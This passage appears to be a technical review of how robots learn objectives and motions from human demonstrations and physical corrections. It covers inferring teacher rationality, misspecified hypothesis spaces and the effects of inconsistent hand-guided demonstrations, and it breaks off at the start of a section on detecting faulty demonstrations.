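Suppose someone pushes the robot's arm sideways to keep the coffee it is carrying further from their white shirt. The robot has features for speed, the table and the laptop, but none for distance from a person, so the push looks much like an accidental one. Treating it as evidence about the table and the laptop would teach the robot something false about both, but if the robot ignores every push that looks odd, it will never learn that the person wants the coffee kept away from their shirt.

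A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can represent. The space is misspecified when the true objective lies outside it. Tracking uncertainty, as Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter does, doesn't help with this, because the filter estimates which of the available weights are most likely and does not account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

### Checking whether any objective fits

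In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the weights θ instead of using a fixed β. If a person's input is improbable under every objective in the hypothesis space, low values of β become the most likely, and the robot learns little from that input.

In an invented example, the robot considers only two objectives. Its current path is right under objective A, but under objective B the cup should be further from the laptop. The table scores each action the person might take, with lower scores being better.

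| The person's choice | Cost under A | Cost under B |
|---|---|---|
| Push away from the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| No push | 0 | 1 |
| Push towards the table | 1.5 | 2 |

The person pushes towards the table, which neither objective favours. With β fixed at 2, the Boltzmann model gives this push a probability of 4.2% under A and 1.6% under B. A robot that started with even odds now gives A a probability of 0.73, and three such pushes would raise it to 0.95. This confidence is unjustified, because both objectives explain the push badly and A is only slightly better.

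Now suppose the robot thinks β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2. When β is 0.1, people act almost at random, so the push has a probability of about 31% under A and 30% under B. The robot then gives the low β a probability of 0.91, and the probability of A falls to 0.53, close to where it started. After three pushes it is still 0.53.

This caution slows learning when the robot can represent the person's preference. If the person pushes away from the laptop, which fits B perfectly, a robot with β fixed at 2 becomes 88% sure of B, but a robot that infers β becomes only 74% sure. The second robot needs three such pushes to reach 95%.

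When β is low for every objective, the designer still has to decide what the robot should do. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask what they meant, while one that people correct only occasionally could ignore the push.

### Tests with guided demonstrations

After some practice, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared each demonstration with 1,500 computer-generated motions, using 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The researchers gave every combination of weights the same overall size so that the values of β would be comparable.

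| What people had to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear objective, and the lowest values of β |
| The same, from a different starting point | No | From some demonstrations, a wish to avoid the laptop, with a high β |
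| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several possible objectives from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

The most likely β was about 100 for one good demonstration and about 1 for all 12 laptop demonstrations combined. Two people had come too close to the laptop, but the robot still found the right objective, so the method can work with a few poor teachers among better ones.

The different starting point caused the clearest failure. Some people happened to keep the cup well away from the laptop while protecting their clothes, and the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that they were trying to protect the laptop too.

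The trouble with the table came from the feature, which added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment. The best possible motion by that measure drops straight down and then skims along the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as they might with their own hand. They understood "close to the table" differently from the robot's designers, so they looked like poor demonstrators of something the robot could represent.

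### Tests with physical corrections

Comparing every objective in this way takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, the robot instead estimates β from how efficiently the person pushed:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of joints, and λ is the weight on effort, as before. Pushing straight down efficiently brings the cup nearer the table. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup comes down a little, most of their effort went into something the features do not capture, and β̂ is low. A person who uses 5.5 units of force when 5 would be enough gets a β̂ about 14 times as high as one who uses 10.

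The robot turns β̂ into a probability q that a feature explains the push. In slightly simplified form, it then scales the update rule of Losey and colleagues by q:

θ_new = θ_old + αq(Φ(ξ_int) − Φ(ξ_plan)).

If q is 1, this is the original rule, and if q is 0, the weights don't change. The robot estimates β̂ separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident. Losey and colleagues updated one feature at a time for the same reason.

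To find out how β̂ relates to q, the researchers told another 12 people which feature of the motion to correct, so they knew the purpose of each push. They then calculated β̂ both as if the robot had that feature and as if it did not. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned from them.

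The main experiment had 12 participants aged 18 to 30. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant corrected both a robot with a fixed β and one that inferred β, without knowing how either worked.

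When the robot lacked the feature, inferring β significantly reduced its regret, measured as the difference in features between its motion and the correct one (p = 0.001). Its weights also shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, inferring β did not significantly change either measure (p = 0.999 and p = 0.158), so the extra caution did no detectable harm.

Participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood them better (p = 0.46) or did the task better (p = 0.35). One would expect this, because inferring β stops the robot from learning something false, but a robot with no feature for height will still carry the cup too high.

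Measuring efficiency could disadvantage untrained people in particular. Someone who braces against the arm or pushes from an awkward angle uses more force than the change requires. The robot might then dismiss a correction it could have interpreted. Only two participants had non-technical backgrounds, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen.

### When a wrong objective fits well

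A richer hypothesis space is more likely to contain the right objective, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that fits. Suppose the robot in the invented example also considers C, keeping the cup away from a shelf overhead. Under C, a push towards the table has a cost of 0 and the other two choices have a cost of 1. If all three objectives are equally likely at first, the probability of C rises to 0.63 after one push towards the table and 0.90 after three. With C included, the probability of the low β after one push is only 0.53, compared with 0.91 without it. The person may not care about the shelf at all, but the robot has little evidence of this.

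A robot with many objectives to choose from can mistake a preference it cannot represent for a familiar one with slight noise. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. Only plentiful and varied input would reveal the difference, such as pushes given after someone has taken down a shelf.

They also acknowledge that a low β can mean either that a feature is missing or that the Boltzmann model describes this person badly, perhaps because the person is clumsy or is exaggerating to make a point. The robot can detect that a push doesn't fit its model, but it can't determine from β alone whether the person slipped.

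### Teaching the missing feature

The robot could ask for help at this point. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes an input for this purpose called a feature trace. The person guides the robot from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to well clear of it. A neural network then learns the feature's value for each state of the robot. The training method assumes that this value falls steadily along every trace, and that all traces have about the same starting value and about the same ending value. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and returns to learning weights.

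In experiments with a seven-jointed arm, learning features from traces took less data and generalised better than learning an objective from complete demonstrations without a list of features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* describes two versions of the robot. One asks for traces when its features cannot explain a correction, and the other learns every feature from traces before it learns any weights.

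A trace is harder for an untrained teacher to give than a push, because the teacher has to work out what the robot is missing and then change that one thing steadily. If someone starts above the laptop, moves away and drifts back, the trace violates the assumption that the feature changes steadily. A mistaken trace could also do more lasting damage than a careless push, because it would distort the feature itself and so affect every objective that uses it.

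Another approach uses no list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared such a method with feature traces on a real robot arm. The method without a feature list did better whenever a feature was missing, even though the other method received ten traces for each missing feature. However, a simulated person gave all the input and always aimed for the right objective, so the comparison provides little evidence about careless teachers.

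Sometimes the robot has the right feature but it is out of date, for instance because somebody has moved the laptop. The method in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates β for each feature to find the one that explains a new push, then updates that feature to match the laptop's new position.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that the person move an object instead of guiding the arm. The robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain the difference. The method builds on feature traces and might suit untrained people, who could slide the laptop along the table without worrying about the robot's wrist. How it would teach a robot to keep a cup upright is less clear, since there is no obvious object to move.

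### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Every method so far assumes something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, a robot cannot work out both what people want and what mistakes they make, however much it observes them.

They divide a person into an objective R and a planner p, which turns an objective into behaviour π, so that

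p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases, but the robot can observe only the person's policy, π. If someone always tips the cup as it passes the shelf, every row of the table predicts this perfectly.

| What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|
| A level cup | Well, except for tipping the cup near shelves |
| Exactly the motion they made | Always does what they want most |
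| Anything but the motion they made | Always does what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Makes this motion whatever the objective |

Any objective fits the person's behaviour if the robot can assume any planner, because the planner could ignore its objective and always produce π. More demonstrations cannot help, since this holds even if the robot knows exactly what the person will do.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that observing people in several environments reduces the ambiguity that arises when the laptop is always at the same edge of the table. This does not necessarily reduce the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the person may tip the cup near every shelf.

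A preference for simple explanations can't separate someone who wants a level cup and usually succeeds from someone who wants a tipped cup and usually fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the objective and the planner together, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. The explanations in the last three rows of the table are also about as short as possible, because they contain little beyond the information that any explanation needs to produce the behaviour.

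These results require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. The remaining claim, that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than the silly ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how detailed human biases are and how much judgements of what is rational differ across cultures and individuals.

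They conclude that a robot needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals and errors are plausible. The robot cannot get these from observation. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Robot designers also build them in, sometimes unintentionally. Bobu and colleagues did not allow negative weights in their demonstration tests, so the robot could never conclude that someone wanted to hold coffee over a laptop. The researchers give practical reasons for this restriction, but it also rules out the reversed objective.

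### Learning how people go wrong

Given some assumptions of this kind, a robot might be able to learn the rest of the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the robot knows the person's goal in some tasks or that people are close to optimal. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

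The simulated demonstrators moved around small grids. Some gave in to nearby rewards, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type came with and without random noise, which made 12 demonstrators in all, including an optimal one. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Share of available reward |
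|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither form of help | 2.6% |

The last row is roughly what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without known goals or a sensible starting point, the learner found explanations that fitted the behaviour but were useless as goals.

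Learning the planner gained about ten points over the Boltzmann model, but the network planned only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, it reached 86.9% after training on known goals, whereas an exact planner reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues say the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit. Their figures support learning the planner more than that suggests, because the exact planner made no allowance for noise and averaged only 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have outperformed the network.

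A bigger obstacle for hand guidance is the amount of data required. The learner with known goals used 7,000 grids to learn the planner. Nobody will guide an arm through 7,000 tasks, so a practical version would need a much simpler model of error, whose few parameters could be estimated by asking a teacher to move the cup to marked points.

Knowing which type of error a person makes may be enough. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several types in random decision problems and a driving task. The learner inferred rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model than when it knew the type of error. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a poor reward nearby because they cannot see a better one further off. A learner that assumes they saw both will conclude that the distant reward is not much better.

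### How accurate the model of the teacher has to be

No model of a teacher will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how badly a small error in the model can distort the objective the robot infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, proves that a tiny error can ruin the inference, but the proof relies on a contrived person. It changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, not at neighbouring ones. A real teacher who tends to tip the cup by 30 degrees presumably also tends to tip it by 29 or 31.

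They also prove that the damage can stay in proportion. If θ\* is the right set of weights and θ̃ the inferred one, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D measures how far the real behaviour diverges from the assumed behaviour. Halving D halves the bound. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising weight has made an action less attractive, raising the weight further must not make the action attractive again. This sounds reasonable for most teachers, who will tilt the cup less the more they care about spilling. It would fail for someone who cares so much that they tense up and start to shake.

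The human evidence comes from ten people playing Lunar Lander rather than guiding a robot arm. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The model's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers mixed in more of the players' real behaviour.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives exact conditions under which a robot with unlimited data can tolerate errors in its assumptions about how a person behaves. A robot that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model still identifies the best behaviour if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one. By this standard, tipping the cup in one demonstration out of ten does no harm, but tipping it in six does.

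Identifying the best behaviour is a fairly weak requirement, because a robot also needs to know the second-best motion when the best one is blocked. If the robot has to rank all behaviour correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only in its value of β.

Errors about movement and time are more serious. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees that the robot will find the best behaviour if it is wrong about how actions change the world or how heavily the person discounts the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even the slightest error of this kind can produce an objective almost unrelated to the true one. This is worrying when people misjudge an arm's inertia.

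The same paper proves that the Boltzmann model cannot guarantee a good result when the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. For example, someone who very slightly prefers a level cup might keep it level 50.5% of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers a tilted one might keep it level 49.5% of the time. A small error in the observed behaviour is enough for the robot to mistake one preference for the other, although they are opposites. However, Skalse and Abate's measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts this mistake as the worst possible error even though neither person would mind much.

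They have their own objection to the measure Hong, Bhatia and Dragan use, the distance between two sets of weights. Doubling every weight changes that distance without changing which motions are better. Two sets of very small weights can also be close together even if they have opposite signs.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible objective, which a single bad case rules out, while Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider average error under favourable conditions. Neither result covers every way a robot can be wrong about a teacher in practice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worst case in which a robot that is wrong about what the teacher could have done learns the opposite of what the teacher wants.

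Many of the bad cases may never arise for an arm with three sensible features. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible objectives could remove some of these cases, provided that the true objective is not excluded. A short list of features therefore makes it harder for the robot to misread a clumsy teacher, but it is also more likely to leave out something like the white shirt.

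## How much do inconsistent demonstrations harm the learned behaviour?

A robot that copies motions instead of inferring an objective doesn't depend on a list of features, but it has to learn one behaviour from demonstrations that differ, because people rarely do a task the same way twice. In the most detailed study of hand guidance, robots succeeded about three times as often after consistent demonstrations as after inconsistent ones. Some of that difference probably comes from clumsiness and some from how the robot combined the demonstrations.

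### Two good routes and a bad average

Suppose a vase stands between the robot and the place where the coffee should go. In half of the demonstrations the person carries the cup 10 centimetres to the left of the vase's centre, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. Each demonstration is fine by itself. Many policies, however, learn by minimising squared error, the average squared distance between what the policy does and what the person did. If the vase is at 0 and the policy takes the cup past it at x, the error is

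½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100.

This error is smallest at x = 0, so the robot carries the cup straight into the vase. Going left, as the person did half the time, would give an error of 200, twice as much. In general, the policy with the lowest squared error outputs the mean of the person's actions for each sensor reading. If the person goes left 80% of the time, the mean is 6 centimetres to the left, which may still hit a wide vase. More demonstrations in the same proportions only make the robot's estimate of that mean more precise.

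Differences in timing cause a similar problem. If the cup passes the vase after three seconds in one demonstration and after six in another, a method that averages positions moment by moment will combine two different parts of the task. Aligning the recordings in time before averaging them reduces this problem.

A policy can avoid averaging if it can represent several routes. It can output a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted set of bell curves, so that one curve can cover the left route and another the right. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a motion step by step, can also keep the routes separate.

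In *Working Backwards*, Limoyo, Konar and colleagues (2023) compared a policy that outputs one Gaussian, which amounts to minimising squared error, with one that outputs a mixture of five. Both learned to put plates in a dish rack from 128 demonstrations the robot had generated itself, and both succeeded about 72% of the time. After the researchers added small random deviations to the demonstrations, the mixture succeeded 88% of the time and the single Gaussian 81%. They suggest that the deviations created more situations with several good actions, which the single Gaussian had to average. This fits the theory, but the gap is only six attempts out of 70.

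A policy that keeps the routes separate still copies hesitations and detours about as often as they occur in the demonstrations. If it chose its route again several times a second, it could also set off to the left and then switch to the right. Many recent policies reduce that risk by predicting a short stretch of motion at a time.

### Measuring consistency

In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr and colleagues tested how the consistency of hand-guided demonstrations relates to what a robot learns. In one experiment, 24 people with an average age of 22 guided a PR2 robot's arm around a cardboard box to press buttons on the box. About 73% had no robotics experience. In each trial, a participant gave one demonstration for each of nine buttons. Everyone did three trials on one day and three more one to three days later, for 144 trials in total.

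In the other experiment, 30 people with an average age of 27 guided a different arm, a UR5, to pick up a bottle from four positions, carry it under an obstacle and put it down. A third of them had never physically interacted with a robot. The bottle was sealed, and the liquid counted as spilled if it touched a line 2 centimetres above its resting level. An experimenter opened and closed the gripper when the participant said to. Everyone gave one set of demonstrations before a practice period and another afterwards, for 60 sets in total.

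The researchers calculated ten measures of each demonstration, then the range of each measure within a set (its highest value minus its lowest). They put the ranges on a common scale and used k-means clustering to divide the sets into two groups. This method places two centres among the data, assigns each set to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its sets, and repeats the last two steps. It produces two groups even if the data do not naturally form two. The researchers called the group with the smaller ranges consistent.

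The last two columns of the table show how many times wider the average range was in the inconsistent group.

| Measure | What it captures | Buttons | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length of the hand | How far the hand travels | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Path length of the joints | How far the joints turn | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Rotation of the hand | How much the hand turns | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| Jerk of the hand | Sudden changes in the hand's acceleration | 1.6 | 3.8 |
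| Jerk of the joints | Sudden changes in the joints' acceleration | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Manipulability | How freely the hand can move | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Distance to joint limits | How much room the joints have left | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Joint effort | How much torque the joints carry | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Curvature | How sharply the path bends | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Legibility | How early the path shows which button it is heading for | 1.0 | Not used |

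The two groups therefore differed mainly in how far and how smoothly the arm moved. Curvature and legibility did not distinguish the sets of button demonstrations.

### Learning from each set

The robot learned with a task-parameterised Gaussian mixture model. This describes the demonstrations from several points of view, for example relative to the starting position and relative to the button. From each point of view, it estimates where the hand should be at every moment and how much the demonstrations vary. It then combines the estimates, giving more weight to those on which the demonstrations agree. Two estimates m₁ and m₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ give the position

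(m₁/σ₁² + m₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose the button is in a new place, so that near the end of the motion the two estimates are 8 centimetres apart. If the demonstrations vary by 5 centimetres relative to the start but only 1 centimetre relative to the button, the hand misses the button by 0.3 centimetres. If they vary by 5 centimetres relative to both, it misses by 4 centimetres. The model also outputs an average position for each moment, so when the demonstrations follow two good routes, it can send the arm between them.

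Sakr and colleagues trained a model on each set and tested it in simulation. To press a button, the learned motion had to reach a target 3 centimetres across without hitting the box or the robot itself. The table shows the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Consistent sets | Inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, the nine demonstrated positions | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Buttons, 49 new positions | 0.63 | 0.22 |
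| Bottle, the four demonstrated positions | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Bottle, 16 new positions | 0.81 | 0.49 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated every set as independent even though each person contributed six sets in the button task and two in the bottle task. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The bottle scores also combine task success with motion quality, so they are not success rates. A robot that failed to pick up the bottle scored 0. Otherwise, half of the score came from picking it up and placing it, and half from keeping it upright with little jerk or acceleration. A robot that kept the bottle upright and moved it perfectly smoothly but put it in the wrong place would have scored 0.75. The comparison is partly circular too, because the researchers used jerk both to sort the demonstrations and to score the motions learned from them.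 The button task avoids this circularity, so its results are easier to trust.

### Does inconsistency cause the failures?

Sakr and colleagues identified the consistent and inconsistent groups from the data afterwards, rather than asking people to be one or the other. They describe the link between consistency and success as "associative rather than causal".

Another possible explanation is that the inconsistent sets contained worse demonstrations. No path to a button is shorter than the direct one, so a wide range of path lengths means that at least one path was long. The range depends only on the two extremes, so eight demonstrations of 1 metre and one of 3.5 metres have a range of 2.5 metres. Nine demonstrations of 3.5 metres each have a range of zero and would look perfectly consistent, even though every path is long. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of disagreement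 from the effect of a few clumsy attempts.

Experience may also explain part of the link. More of the inconsistent sets came from people's first trial than from later ones. As people got used to the arm, they presumably became both more consistent and better at avoiding the box.

The inconsistent group was also small. In the bottle task, the average score over all the sets was 0.73. This is close to the consistent group's 0.79, so only about seven of the 60 sets can have been inconsistent.

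Sakr and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on the same bottle demonstrations. At the demonstrated positions, it scored 0.84 after consistent sets and 0.70 after inconsistent ones. The Gaussian model had scored only 0.25 after inconsistent sets, so much of the harm seems to have come from how that model averaged the demonstrations.

However, the diffusion model may have mostly memorised its demonstrations. At new positions it scored 0.26 after training on consistent sets and 0.22 after inconsistent ones, far below the Gaussian model. The researchers attribute this to training on only four demonstrations per participant, when such models usually need dozens or hundreds. With so few demonstrations, a teacher has to choose between the Gaussian model, which is sensitive to inconsistency, and the diffusion model, which barely generalises.

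Consistency doesn't show that the teacher is right either. Some participants at first pushed the robot's shoulder joint to its limit to get around the box, but found a smoother way with practice. Someone who pushed the joint to its limit every time would have had small ranges and could have counted as consistent.

Some variation is also useful. A robot taught to pick up a bottle from only one place has little information about how to pick it up elsewhere, and Sakr and colleagues acknowledge that too much uniformity may limit generalisation. Ideally the teacher would vary the bottle's position but handle it in much the same way each time.

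### How well the measures predict success

According to the paper's abstract, the consistency measures predict 70% of task success in the button experiment and 89% in the bottle experiment. These figures describe how closely an equation fits the data the researchers used to build it, not the share of new cases it would get right.

Simple equations fitted poorly, so the researchers used stepwise regression, in which software adds and removes terms to improve the fit. The possible terms were the ranges, the consistency label, the squares of the ranges and products of any two of these.

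| What the equation predicts | Data points | Terms kept | Variation explained | Adjusted for the number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, demonstrated positions | 144 | 25 | 70.2% | 63.9% |
| Buttons, new positions | 144 | 27 | 75.6% | 69.9% |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions | 60 | 15 | 88.6% | 84.7% |
| Bottle, new positions | 60 | 19 | 90.7% | 86.2% |

The bottle task had up to 64 possible terms but only 60 data points. Fifteen terms made of random numbers would explain about a quarter of the variation on average, and the best 15 out of 64 would explain considerably more. The adjusted figures correct for the terms the software kept, but not for those it tried and dropped. The paper reports no test of the equations on people whose data weren't used to fit them.

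The coefficient of the consistency label also varies widely between equations. In standard deviations of the success score, it is +0.72 for the demonstrated buttons, −1.23 for the new buttons and +6.93 for the new bottle positions. Some equations also include products of the label with other terms, so these coefficients don't measure its whole effect. Still, equations that differ this much are unlikely to work for another robot or task.

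The simple correlations are more believable. In both experiments, sets of demonstrations with wider ranges of path length and jerk led to less success. An equation using only the four most influential measures explained 45% of the variation in the button task. A teacher could probably use these measures to notice that something is wrong, but not yet to predict how well the robot will do.

### Practice and mixed demonstrations

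People became better teachers with a little practice. The average score for the demonstrated buttons rose from 0.52 in the first trial to 0.85 in the sixth, and the average for new buttons rose from 0.51 to 0.70. In the bottle task, scores rose from 0.66 to 0.80 at the demonstrated positions and from 0.73 to 0.82 at new ones.

Most of the improvement in the button task appeared between the two days. Scores for the demonstrated buttons did not change significantly within either session. The researchers link this to earlier findings that sleep helps people learn motor skills, but nobody did both sessions on the same day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sleep from that of practice. Path length became more consistent after one trial, and jerk and effort did after two.

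The 2022 study by Sakr and colleagues looked at differences between people. Its 27 participants, who were given no instructions on how to teach, guided a PR2 to press buttons on an easy face of the box and on one that was harder to reach. The researchers called people fast adapters if the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time on both faces after their first session, and slow adapters otherwise. Six of the 12 fast adapters said they had robotics experience, as did four of the 15 slow adapters.

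On the hard face, slow adapters' demonstrations led to success about 49% of the time in the first session and 87% by the end of the second. Fast adapters had reached 90% by the end of the first session. Across both faces, the gap between the groups fell from 21 percentage points to 4. Part of this narrowing is expected from how the researchers formed the groups. Some people will have counted as slow adapters because of an unlucky first session, and their scores would probably have risen anyway.

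For the slow adapters, the researchers also compared a model trained on nine good demonstrations with one trained on 27 of mixed quality. The model trained on nine performed 14% better. However, they defined good demonstrations as those from which the robot had learned well, which gave the smaller set an advantage. The comparison would have been fairer if they had chosen the nine demonstrations before training any models.

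This study and the later button experiment used the same robot, kind of task and ethics approval number, so they may have shared some participants. Their results are therefore not necessarily independent.

Mandlekar and colleagues popularised the idea that a few good demonstrations can beat many mixed ones in their 2021 paper *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which used teleoperation. As Sakr and colleagues summarise it, policies trained on one skilled person's demonstrations succeeded more often than policies trained on larger datasets from several people of varying skill. That comparison changes both the number of teachers and their skill, so it doesn't show how much harm results when equally skilled people demonstrate a task in different ways.

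### People compared with machines

Another way to estimate the harm from human inconsistency is to compare people's demonstrations with those of a machine that does the task almost identically each time. Limoyo and colleagues had a robot take plates out of a dish rack and then play the motion backwards to produce demonstrations of putting plates in. They trained one policy on these demonstrations and another on demonstrations that people gave by guiding the arm.

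The hand-guided demonstrations averaged 41.66 steps (about 8.3 seconds), with a standard deviation of 5.69 steps. The machine's demonstrations averaged 29.41 steps (5.9 seconds), with a standard deviation of 2.22 steps. Policies trained on the hand-guided demonstrations did about 20% worse at almost every dataset size. They often put the plate at the wrong angle or left it unstable, and they had trouble opening the gripper at the right time.

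The researchers suggest the human demonstrations were of lower quality, but they did not test this separately. The machine's demonstrations also contained the added random deviations, which had improved the mixture policy by nearly 16 percentage points in the earlier comparison and could account for most of the gap. Each result came from only 24 attempts, and the paper doesn't describe the people who guided the arm.

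The deviations made the demonstrations less consistent but improved the policies. A robot that has seen the plate slightly out of place can learn to bring it back. Similarly, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that worse-looking demonstrations can sometimes be more useful for training.

Machine-generated demonstrations can vary as much as human ones. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, policies pretrained only on human demonstrations later performed better than policies whose training also included machine-generated ones. The paper notes that the machine-generated demonstrations varied in quality.

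### Are large pretrained models less sensitive?

Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers pretrain it on many tasks and then fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of a new one. Recent evidence is mixed on whether pretraining keeps hesitations and detours in those demonstrations from harming the learned behaviour. This evidence comes from teleoperation and machine-generated motions, not from untrained people guiding a robot by hand.

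In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a model with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. They write that ordinary training on varied demonstrations makes a model average different strategies, even though the part that generates actions can represent several. To address this, they label the training data with its speed, quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The robot can then learn from poor demonstrations, and an operator can ask it for a fast, high-quality motion without mistakes.

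In one experiment, researchers trained a large model to fold shirts and shorts using the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and then all of them. Without labels showing which demonstrations were poor, the model could get worse as they added poorer data, but with labels it kept improving. Poor demonstrations can therefore harm even a large model, though it can benefit from them if they are labelled.

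In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), Yan, Gong and colleagues found a less clear benefit from labels. They pretrained three models on 5,000 teleoperated demonstrations in simulation, scoring each demonstration by the share of time it made progress. After fine-tuning, they tested each model 1,200 times on 24 tasks. The last column shows the average gain from labels over three training runs, relative to the success rate without labels.

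| Model | Success without labels | Success with labels | Average gain over three runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 3.9% (5.8) |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 23.4% (45.4) |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 5.6% (5.4) |

The strongest model, π0.5, gained least, possibly because it already coped with poor demonstrations. But the models differed in how they started and in which parts the researchers trained, and Yan and colleagues say their comparison does not isolate the causes. The results also varied greatly between training runs. On a real robot, labels produced two extra successes in 240 attempts.

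Differences between teachers can matter even if all of them are competent. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that people's individual habits, particularly differences in how fast they moved, caused problems for a large pretrained model. Correcting for this improved performance by 15%, the same gain as using 2.5 times the pretraining data.

These studies mostly concern the demonstrations used in pretraining. Someone teaching a robot at home would supply the few demonstrations used in fine-tuning, where each one has more influence. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a winning competition entry. Before fine-tuning π0.5, the team shortened or replanned demonstrations with needless pauses and repeated approaches. The team evidently expected such flaws to matter, but the win doesn't show how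 much this step contributed.

Even successful machine-generated demonstrations can be poor material for fine-tuning. In *DATAFARM* (2026), a version of π0.5 completed an average of 27% of the steps in a set of tasks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a planner's motions raised this to only 43%, although every motion had solved its task. When the researchers made the planner's motions resemble the model's pretraining data, the average rose to 85%. Adjusting the timing mattered most, and the robot failed every attempt without it.

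This could be a particular problem for hand guidance. People guide an arm slowly and stop at objects, so their demonstrations may differ in timing from the teleoperated ones these models train on. The robot could therefore be badly prepared to learn from them even when the teacher is consistent.

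## Can faulty demonstrations be found and removed or repaired?

Bad demonstrations can be deleted before training, but nothing in the recordings marks them as bad. Watching every recording takes a long time, and the watcher may miss a joint that is close to its limit, so researchers have tried to automate the search. When a robot infers an objective, a low β can already serve as a warning sign. For robots that copy motions, software scores each demonstration by how well it agrees with the others, how predictable its actions are, or how training on it would change the policy.

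### Comparing each demonstration with the rest

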